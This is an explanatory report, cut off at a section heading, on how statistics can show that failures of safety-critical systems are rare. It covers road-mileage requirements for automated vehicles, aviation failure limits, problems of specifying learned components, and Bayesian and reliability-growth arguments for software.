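# Proving that failures are rare: road-test statistics, safety standards for learned components, and general-purpose AI

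## What does it mean to demonstrate that a failure is rare?

Some engineered systems, such as aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals, can kill many people but almost never do. Before one of them enters service, its makers have to show that its worst failures will stay rare. This is hard to show by counting failures, because they happen so seldom. Automated vehicles, which use a computer to steer, brake and accelerate, now pose the same problem on public roads. People drive an enormous distance between fatal crashes, so an automated vehicle can run for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. These vehicles also rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. General-purpose AI systems such as chatbots and software agents rely on learned components too, and their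 developers face a similar problem in showing that failures are rare.

### Rates, exposure and the human benchmark

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in miles for a car, flight hours for an airplane, or conversations for a chatbot. To find out whether a fleet of automated vehicles causes deaths more often than human drivers do, an evaluator first needs the human drivers' fatality rate as a benchmark.

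*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, uses US road statistics from 2013. That year 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. That is one death per 92 million miles, which would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year about 9,000 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, with 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Many go unreported, so the true figures may be nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes.

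The benchmark fatality rate changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, gives a series that peaks at 1.38 in 2021 and falls to a projected 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives the latest official estimate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so this figure is best compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025. The National Safety Council keeps a separate count, and its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) puts the rate for that half-year at 1.12. The rate varies more between states than between these two counts. In the first quarter of 2026, it was an estimated 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi.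 A claim that a system is "safer than a human driver" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which drivers, where and when.

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure probability in advance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airplane systems, calls for each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. By comparison, at 25 miles an hour, the average speed that Kalra and Paddock assume for a test fleet, the human benchmark is roughly 270 deaths per billion hours of driving.

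The aviation figure of one in a billion comes from fairly rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That allowed one accident per ten million hours from all system-design causes combined. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each condition. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. The guidance also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it does not accept a favourable calculation where experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

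### What a clean record can show

Suppose the fleet has driven 10 million miles and killed nobody. If it were exactly as dangerous as human drivers in 2013, the expected number of deaths would be 0.109. On the usual simplifying assumption that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.109), or about 90%. A fleet five times as dangerous would still have no deaths 58% of the time. The clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the fleet is as safe as human drivers rather than five times as dangerous.

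Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if the test were repeated many times. If an evaluator reports with 95% confidence that the death rate is below some figure, the method they used gives a correct bound in 95 of 100 such tests. This does not mean that this particular fleet has a 95% probability of being safe. Kalra and Paddock point out that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the bound or does not. Confidence levels of 95% and 99% are common, but the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

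A high confidence level limits the risk of concluding that the fleet is safer than human drivers when it is not. The opposite mistake, finding no improvement when the fleet is safer, also leads to deaths if it keeps worse drivers on the road for longer. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. For deaths, at 95% confidence, the 10-million-mile test has no power, because even a fleet that never kills anyone can do no better than zero deaths, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would match that result nine times in ten. A test needs at least hundreds of millions of miles to have any chance of success.

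Injuries are more informative than deaths over the same distance. At the human rate, the evaluator would expect between seven and eight injuries, so a record with none would be strong evidence of a low injury rate. But counting injuries cannot show whether a low injury rate implies a low death rate.

The rate also depends on where the fleet goes. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Its operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, treat the domain as a profile without the frequencies, and define the probability of failure in a randomly drawn driving scenario as

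θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x ranges over all scenarios in the domain, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the weight of x in real use.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the fleet causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary conditions and 8 in rain at night. If 5% of its miles fall on rainy nights, the overall rate is 0.88, below the human rate of 1.09. If 15% do, the overall rate is 1.63, above the human rate, even though the software and the design domain are the same.

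For the same reason, a count of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were of a kind that causes a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove many of these faults and barely change the failure rate.

### Why learned components make the problem sharper

Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, so they do not have to rely on counting failures alone. ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, assumes that such a specification exists and is complete, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). This assumption fails for learned components. Nobody knows how to write down in full what counts as a pedestrian, for example, which is much of the reason for using machine learning. A finite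 set of training examples takes the place of the specification, which would cover a potentially infinite range of inputs, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes.

Perception is the hardest part to specify. Engineers can usually state mathematically what they want from a learned controller, but *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) finds no clear way to do so for the component that has to detect everything relevant in a scene. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) tries treating the test data as the requirements and the training data as the design, but still concludes that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. Developers can specify what the data must contain and check a trained model for particular properties. These partial remedies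 rule out some errors, but developers have to assess the rest statistically.

A written rule also lets a tester reason about inputs that nobody tried. If a program brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres, a tester can read the code and run a few tests around that threshold to establish how it behaves at every other gap. A neural network has no such rule to read, and good behaviour on two similar images doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a third that lies between them. Testing enough inputs to cover the whole space is infeasible. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, recall a standard result that even for a function of limited steepness, determining its value to within ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations, where d is the number of variables. With ε at 0.1, that means 1,000 evaluations for three variables and ten billion for ten.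 A small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 variables. This is a worst case, and real street scenes make up only a tiny fraction of the possible images, but no one can specify exactly which images belong to that fraction.

Average accuracy, the figure developers quote most often, can hide the errors that matter. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on the same million images of pedestrians and miss 1,000, so both are 99.9% accurate. If wheelchair users appear in 2,000 of the images, one classifier could miss half of those while the other misses none.

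| | Missed among 2,000 images of wheelchair users | Missed among 998,000 images of other pedestrians | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2 | 998 | 99.9% |
| Classifier B | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

Classifier A misses one in 1,000 images of pedestrians, whoever is in them, while classifier B misses half the images of wheelchair users. The difference is larger on the road than it appears in the table, because a vehicle sees the same person in many successive images. If A's misses are random, it will almost certainly detect the person in the next image. If B fails on a certain kind of wheelchair, it may miss the user in every image until the collision. B's error rate also depends on how many pedestrians use wheelchairs. Near a hospital where 4% do, it rises from 0.1% to 2%, while A's stays the same. A tester who breaks down the results by type of pedestrian will find B's problem at once,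 provided that somebody thought of wheelchair users as a type. A random test set of 10,000 images will very probably contain no example of a kind of pedestrian who appears once in a million images.

Ordinary training does little to prevent a classifier like B. It lowers the average error over the training examples in small steps, and it estimates the direction of each step, the gradient, from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary and safety-critical ones, and assume that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add noise. If the critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, then, under a further assumption of independence, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with only the critical examples. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and a batch of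 1,000 examples will nearly always contain no critical one. The two assumptions are somewhat in tension, because Liu and Feng defend independence mainly for the beginning of training, when the model may well have the most left to learn from ordinary examples, so the factor of a million is best taken as an illustration of the mechanism.

Developers can also change the training objective. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019), researchers trained a driving network on conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages only the losses beyond a chosen threshold, so only the examples the network handled worst in each batch affected the next training update. The network did significantly better on rare events and somewhat worse in common driving. The neglect of rare errors is therefore partly a result of the training objective. However, reweighting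 can't help with situations that are missing from the data, and a developer who has reduced a rare error must still count failures to show that it is now rarer.

### Three different claims of safety

Someone who calls an automated vehicle safe may mean that it is safer than human drivers on average, that its failure rate is below an absolute limit, or that it is free of unreasonable risk. A fleet can meet one of these standards and fail another. A fleet that causes 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles has a lower rate than the US average for 2025, though not lower than the recent rate in Massachusetts, and it would fail an absolute limit of, say, 0.1. If a third of those deaths came from a known inability to see wheelchair users, and the maker had put off a cheap repair, most people would call the risk unreasonable even though the fleet did better than the national average.

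A claim that a fleet is safer than the average human driver compares two uncertain rates, and the result depends heavily on which drivers are chosen for comparison. According to figures that Kalra and Paddock collected, alcohol played a part in 41% of US fatal crashes and distraction in 10%, so a fleet can be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one. An absolute limit on the failure rate needs no comparison group, but someone has to justify the number, and no realistic test can directly confirm a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

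Freedom from unreasonable risk is a judgement about particular hazards. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk and that the framework relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to UN News (2026), the systems must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), used the phrase "competent and careful", which is a stricter standard than the average behind the 1.09 figure.

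How to recognise an unreasonable risk is still under discussion. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal by the engineering society SAE for the accompanying guidance, would treat a performance limitation as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared design domain supports that conclusion. Standards such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also require more than a statistical record. But SAE's test still includes frequency, so a manufacturer that bases its argument on unreasonable risk needs some estimate of how often the rare failure happens.

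## How many miles would a road test need?

The most direct way to measure how often a rare failure happens is to drive the vehicle on public roads and count the failures. The distance required depends on what the evaluator wants to show. Showing that the failure rate is below some limit takes the least driving, and measuring the rate precisely takes much more. Showing that the vehicle is slightly better than a human driver can take a test fleet centuries.

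### Miles without a single failure

The shortest test is one with no failures. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial. If the vehicle fails with probability F in any given mile, its reliability, R = 1 − F, is the probability that it completes a mile without failing. The probability that it completes n miles in a row without failing is R^n.

To claim that the failure rate is below F, the evaluator needs a test long enough that a vehicle with a rate of F would probably have failed somewhere along the way. The probability that such a vehicle has at least one failure in n miles is the confidence level:

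C = 1 − R^n

Solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is small, ln(R) is very nearly −F. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −3.00. The two minus signs cancel, which leaves

n ≈ 3 / F

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a machine that fails once in 100 trials, the exact formula gives 298 trials and the rule gives 300. For rates as low as those of fatal crashes, the two are practically identical. The rule also works in reverse. After n miles without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a limit called the zero-failure bound.

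For the fleet with a clean record over 10 million miles, the rule gives a bound of 30 per 100 million miles for both deaths and injuries. That is about 27 times the human death rate but less than half the human injury rate. Fortune (2016) quoted a RAND warning that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. The warning is right about deaths but too broad about injuries, at least for a fleet that causes very few of them.

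A fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to bring the bound for deaths down to 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagine a test fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles an hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to finish. When they wrote, no known fleet was that large. Google had 55 automated cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had been in 11 crashes. Two of the crashes involved an injury and none involved a death. Human drivers would be expected to have about one reported injury over that distance, so there was too little data to tell whether the cars were better or worse than people.

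The required distance rises with the confidence level. The fleet needs 64 million miles at 50% confidence, 127 million at 75% and 422 million at 99%. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule from an exact binomial test and extends it to 99.99% confidence, where the rule's 3 becomes 9.2. According to the paper, a clean record means that either the vehicle meets the limit or the test produced a very improbable result. Making that result 500 times less probable, from 5% to 0.01%, only triples the distance.

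The test also gets longer as human drivers get safer, because the rule of three divides by their fatality rate. A clean test against the 2021 US rate of 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles would take 217 million miles, and one against the early 2026 rate of 1.02 would take 294 million. Gottschalk and colleagues use German rates for 2019, which were 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres overall and 1.1 on motorways. A clean test would take about 465 million miles against the overall rate and about 1.7 billion against the motorway rate. Motorcyclists in the US die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out of the benchmark lowers it and lengthens the test.

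In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, for instance by comparing driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

The zero-failure test would also often fail fleets that are safer than human drivers, because a single death is enough to fail it. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have only a 9% chance of driving the 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance. To have an 80% chance of passing, a fleet would need a death rate about 93% below the human rate.

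### Measuring the rate

Real vehicles will sometimes fail, so Kalra and Paddock also ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to a given precision. The estimate is the number of failures, x, divided by the distance. If failures occur independently, x typically varies by about √x from one test to another. A count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10%, while a count of 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1%. Driving farther therefore makes the estimate more precise only because the fleet records more failures.

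For a relative error of at most δ with 95% confidence, the number of failures must be

x = (1.96 / δ)²

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that approximates the scatter of a large count. Keeping the error to at most 20% requires a count of 96 deaths. If the true rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 8.8 billion, for the expected number of deaths to reach 96. That would take the 100-car fleet 400 years. The estimate would still be fairly coarse, with a range from about 0.87 to 1.31 deaths per 100 million miles. Halving the error to 10% quadruples the distance to 35 billion miles, and a 5% error requires 141 billion.

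A safer vehicle's death rate is therefore harder to measure. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have to drive 88 billion miles before an evaluator could measure its rate to within 20%, because it would take ten times as many miles to produce the same 96 deaths. Showing only that the rate is low would take far fewer miles, since a few hundred million with hardly any deaths would be enough.

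### Showing an improvement over human drivers

The comparison with human drivers is the one that matters most to regulators and the public. Kalra and Paddock set it up as a significance test. The evaluator starts from the assumption that the fleet is no better than human drivers and gives it up only if the number of deaths is low enough. Let H be the human rate and A the true improvement, so that the fleet's rate is (1 − A)H. With x deaths in n miles, the fleet passes at 95% confidence if

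(x + 1.645√x) / n < H

The term 1.645√x allows for chance variation. The multiplier is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because the evaluator is guarding only against calling the fleet better when it is not.

Suppose the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles it would cause 43 deaths on average, where human drivers would cause 54. The margin for a count of 43 is about 11, the same as the gap between the two figures, so the average result falls on the pass mark. About half of tests would record more deaths than that and fail, which means the test has a statistical power of only 50%, even though it would take the 100-car fleet about 225 years.

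To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add a second margin of 0.842, again from the normal distribution:

n = (1 − A)H × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (AH)]²

For a 20% improvement, this comes to 11 billion miles and about 500 years. The same methods give much shorter distances for injuries and crashes, which are more frequent. The table shows the distances and the time the 100-car fleet would need to drive them.

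| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

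Crashes occur about 170 times as often as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates proportionally faster. Developers have looked for still more frequent events, such as disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over because the vehicle seems about to cause an accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the difficult rare cases. A car can also go a long way without a disengagement by driving on easy roads. The shorter distances in the right-hand columns therefore apply only to claims about injuries and crashes.

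### How the size of the improvement changes the answer

Rearranging the formula shows what drives the distance:

n = [(1 − A) / A²] × 6.19 / H

Here 6.19 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842. The improvement appears squared in the denominator, so halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the distance, which grows without limit as the improvement approaches zero. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, a 10% improvement 51 billion, and a 5% improvement 215 billion, which would take the 100-car fleet nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock call the last figure "almost ludicrous".

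The formula gives distances that are too short when a fleet is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate, it gives 78 million miles at 50% power and 177 million at 80% power. Neither can be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate.

The error comes from the normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock note applies when the expected number of failures is above 30. At an 80% improvement and 177 million miles, the fleet would cause 0.4 deaths on average, and a bell curve poorly describes a count that is nearly always zero or one. With 80% power, the expected number of deaths is above 30 only for improvements of up to about 31%. For larger improvements, the evaluator should use the Poisson distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count when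 failures are independent and the rate is constant.

The exact test works as follows. The evaluator decides in advance how many deaths to allow, and then finds the distance over which a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of staying within that number. If the human rate would produce m deaths on average over that distance, the condition for allowing no deaths is

e^(−m) = 0.05

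and the condition for allowing one is

e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05

The solutions are m = 3.00 for zero failures and m = 4.74 for one. NIST, the US standards agency, lists these factors in its handbook for engineers who plan reliability tests, along with 6.30 for two failures and 7.75 for three. Dividing each factor by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives the distance in miles. The same distribution, with the fleet's own, lower rate, then gives the test's power.

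| Deaths allowed | Miles needed at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the fleet's rate is 80% below the human rate | Chance of passing if it is 50% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 711 million | 93% | 46% |

For the fleet with an 80% improvement, the 435-million-mile test with at most one death has a power of 75%. Reaching the conventional 80% power requires the next longer test, 578 million miles with at most two deaths, which has a power of 87%. This is more than three times the 177 million miles from the normal approximation. The handbook recommends allowing more failures until the test becomes unacceptably long, because shorter tests too often reject equipment that is good enough. The evaluator has to fix the number of deaths allowed before the test begins. An evaluator who sees a death at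 270 million miles and then extends the test to 435 million gives the fleet a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of a wrong conclusion above 5%.

The table repeats the exact calculation for other improvements to show how much the approximation matters. All its figures are for deaths, at 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

| True improvement over human drivers | Normal approximation | Exact Poisson test | Time for 100 cars (exact test) |
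|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 222 billion | 10,100 years |
| 10% | 51 billion | 54 billion | 2,500 years |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 590 years |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 81 years |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 26 years |

The approximation underestimates the distance needed for every improvement, though only slightly for small ones. It calculates the margin for chance from the number of deaths the fleet causes, when it should use the larger number that human drivers would cause over the same distance. Correcting this does not change Kalra and Paddock's judgment that a 100-car fleet could not practically demonstrate any improvement between 5% and 90%. But for a large improvement, the correct distance is several hundred million miles, not several tens of millions or several billion.

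The evaluator can also shorten the test by setting a weaker requirement. Kalra and Paddock mention the non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one. Suppose a regulator would accept a fleet whose death rate is at most 20% above the human rate, and the fleet's true rate is 20% below it. The test then has to detect a gap twice as wide, and the exact distance required falls from 12.9 billion miles to about 3.6 billion. However, a fleet somewhat worse than human drivers may pass.

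### A flawed system that looks perfect

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a test of a given length cannot detect. They compared a vehicle that never causes an accident with one that causes an accident with a small probability p in each sample, such as an hour of driving. The flawed vehicle causes one accident on average in 1/p samples, so that many samples might seem enough to expose it.

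They prove that it is not enough. The probability that the flawed vehicle gets through 1/p independent samples without an accident is

(1 − p)^(1/p)

For any x between 0 and 0.1, 1 − x is at least e^(−2x). So when p is below 0.1, the probability of a clean record is at least e^(−2), or 13.5%. The true value for small p is close to e^(−1), or 37%, so the flawed vehicle has the same record as the perfect one in more than a third of such tests.

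No fixed rule for judging the record can therefore reliably separate the two vehicles. A rule that accepts a clean record will accept the flawed vehicle 37% of the time, and a rule that rejects a clean record will always reject the perfect vehicle. Cleverer analysis of the accident count can't help, because the two records are identical when the flawed vehicle has no accidents. The flawed vehicle's chance of a clean record also stays near 37% however small p is, so a safer system is no easier to test in this sense.

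The lemma and the rule of three describe the same arithmetic. After k/p samples, the flawed vehicle still has a clean record with probability of about e^(−k), which is 37% for k = 1, 14% for k = 2 and 5% for k = 3. A clean record therefore reaches 95% confidence at three times the average interval between failures. The comparison with a perfect vehicle is the easiest, since a single accident settles it. To distinguish a vehicle with a failure probability of p from one with 0.8p, an evaluator has to compare two counts, which takes well over 100/p samples at the usual confidence and power.

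The mileage figures that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw from the lemma are rougher than the lemma. They put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and assume a speed of 30 miles an hour, so they calculate that a test would need 30 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers. That calculation treats 1/p hours of driving as enough, although their lemma shows that it is not. At 95% confidence, the distance would be 90 million miles. Their human fatality rate is also about three times the rate in US statistics for 2013, and correcting for that brings the distance back to roughly 275 million miles.

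They also argue that society will demand machines a thousand times safer than people, with a fatality probability of one in a billion per hour. They derive this target from aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags, and no survey or regulation supports it. By their arithmetic, a road test to show this would take 30 billion miles, or 90 billion at 95% confidence. They use this result to support their own alternative, a formal model of careful driving that engineers can check mathematically. Their commercial interest in that alternative is a reason to treat the thousandfold target with some caution, though it does not affect the proof.

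Gottschalk and colleagues obtain even larger numbers for the perception system alone. They assume that people will expect automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may account for between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk. In the most favourable case, the test covers 15 billion kilometres. People would have to label the camera images by hand so that evaluators could check the system's perception against them. With one image every ten metres, the labelling would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. They call several of these assumptions ad hoc, and the total cost changes in direct proportion to each of them.

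### What "billions of miles" does and does not establish

The calculations show the limits of what a developer can prove before release by counting road deaths. They are not evidence that automated vehicles are dangerous. Gottschalk and colleagues say this about their own result, and they expect such systems to drive better than people in the long run. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers from its first day, yet its developer could be unable to prove it for years.

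The question could still be answered after release. The statistics determine how many miles a test needs, but the estimates that it would take centuries also assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 10,000 cars driven just as hard would cover 2.2 billion miles a year, so it could finish the 435-million-mile test in about ten weeks and the 12.9-billion-mile test in six years. A commercial operator such as Waymo adds to its mileage with every passenger it carries, so the 2016 argument is weaker for a large fleet in service than for a prototype. But once 10,000 cars are on public roads, the system has already been released, and the public is bearing the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

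Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 12.9 billion miles, over which the fleet would cause about 113 deaths and human drivers about 141. A fleet that was 20% more dangerous would cause about 169 deaths over the same distance. An evaluator could stop the test early if deaths mounted quickly, but could not confirm a modest improvement until many people had died.

The human fatality rate would also change during such a long test. According to NHTSA's figures, the US rate fell by about 20% between 2021 and 2025. That is as large as the improvement in the main example, so a fleet that was 20% better than human drivers at the start of the test could be only equal to them a few years later. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, and point out that allowing for its uncertainty would increase the distance needed. Chance adds little to that uncertainty for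 the national average, because a count of 32,719 deaths is precise to within about 1%. For a single city with 50 deaths a year, the margin would be about 28%.

The formulas also assume that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. Zhao and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that may not hold when developers update the software or the environment changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are the strictest, concluding that changing a single line of the planning software means starting the test again. Deaths in the same crash are not independent, so a careful evaluator would count fatal crashes instead of deaths. Koopman, who calls the RAND study dated, lists software updates and changing conditions among the threats to any such calculation. His objections mostly reduce what a long record without failures can prove, so they offer no way to shorten the test.

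The calculations above use only how often the vehicle has failed, so a shorter test requires other information. Engineers usually know more about the vehicle than that, and Bayesian methods can combine their knowledge with the mileage. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, accelerated testing and tests of chosen scenarios, but they expect some uncertainty to remain at release. They therefore propose pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability, under regulations that officials revise on a fixed schedule as results come in.

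## Can evidence about the design reduce the number of miles?

Before a vehicle first drives on a public road, engineers have reviewed its design, tested its parts and often added a second system to catch the errors of the first. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to take this evidence into account, by estimating the probability that the vehicle is safe before the road test and then updating it with the result. How much this reduces the number of test miles depends on how confident the assessor is at the start and what justifies that confidence. In the early 1990s, researchers who studied software for aircraft and nuclear plants also asked whether such evidence could reduce the amount of testing.

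### Software that must almost never fail

The aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that more than ten copies are rarely affordable.

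The aviation limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a system with this failure rate still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what a clean test shows to an observer who knows almost nothing else about the software. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and treat all rates as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the software runs for another t hours without one is

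R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. It would need to have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for another billion.

Observers usually know something about the software before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that assuming complete ignorance is rather unrealistic. They therefore also calculated what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be 50% confident, after only 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that the software will run for a million hours. In one example, the observer has to start with 45.8% confidence, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

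### Good practice and a history of repairs

One possible source of prior confidence is the way a company develops its software. Suppose that a development method has produced n systems, and all of them met their reliability target. For an observer with no other knowledge, the probability that the next system will meet it too is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the probability that the next system also succeeds is 11/12. Even this may be too favourable, because it depends on the new project being like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. Combining a good development record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they conclude that the improvement is not dramatic.

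A history of repairs is another source of evidence. Engineers fix a fault each time the program fails, and a reliability growth model extrapolates the lengthening intervals between failures. Such models can predict modest levels of reliability well, but reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

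Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to six experimental programs and extended the trend to the reliability that an aircraft system needs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Growth models also usually assume that repairs work, but a bad repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program less reliable by any amount.

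Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. The eight models disagreed at first, but after the researchers corrected them for their past errors, most gave a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The researchers recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe, because the latest software update may have made the vehicle much worse and the forecast would not change until the next failure. Disengagements also depend on the safety driver, who may pay less attention in a vehicle that rarely makes mistakes and miss a dangerous situation. This would lower the disengagement rate without making the vehicle safer.

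In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their first paper and found that its basic argument still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these raised a new doubt about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of checking the answers. Nobody was collecting good evidence on how well recommended practices worked, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B, a reactor from 20 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure probability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. They rejected the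 common reading of their first paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, for all systems.

They had also come to think that good practice in avoiding and removing faults makes it more probable that a program has no faults at all, but does not directly show that its failure rate is below a particular figure. An assessor might reasonably give a short, thoroughly verified shutdown program a high probability of being free of faults, but could not do the same for a self-driving system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) observes that software cannot be expected to be fault-free when it relies on imperfect machine learning for a task as complex as driving. The assessor of a learned component therefore needs grounds for believing that its failures are rare, which is harder to establish.

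### How conservative Bayesian inference works

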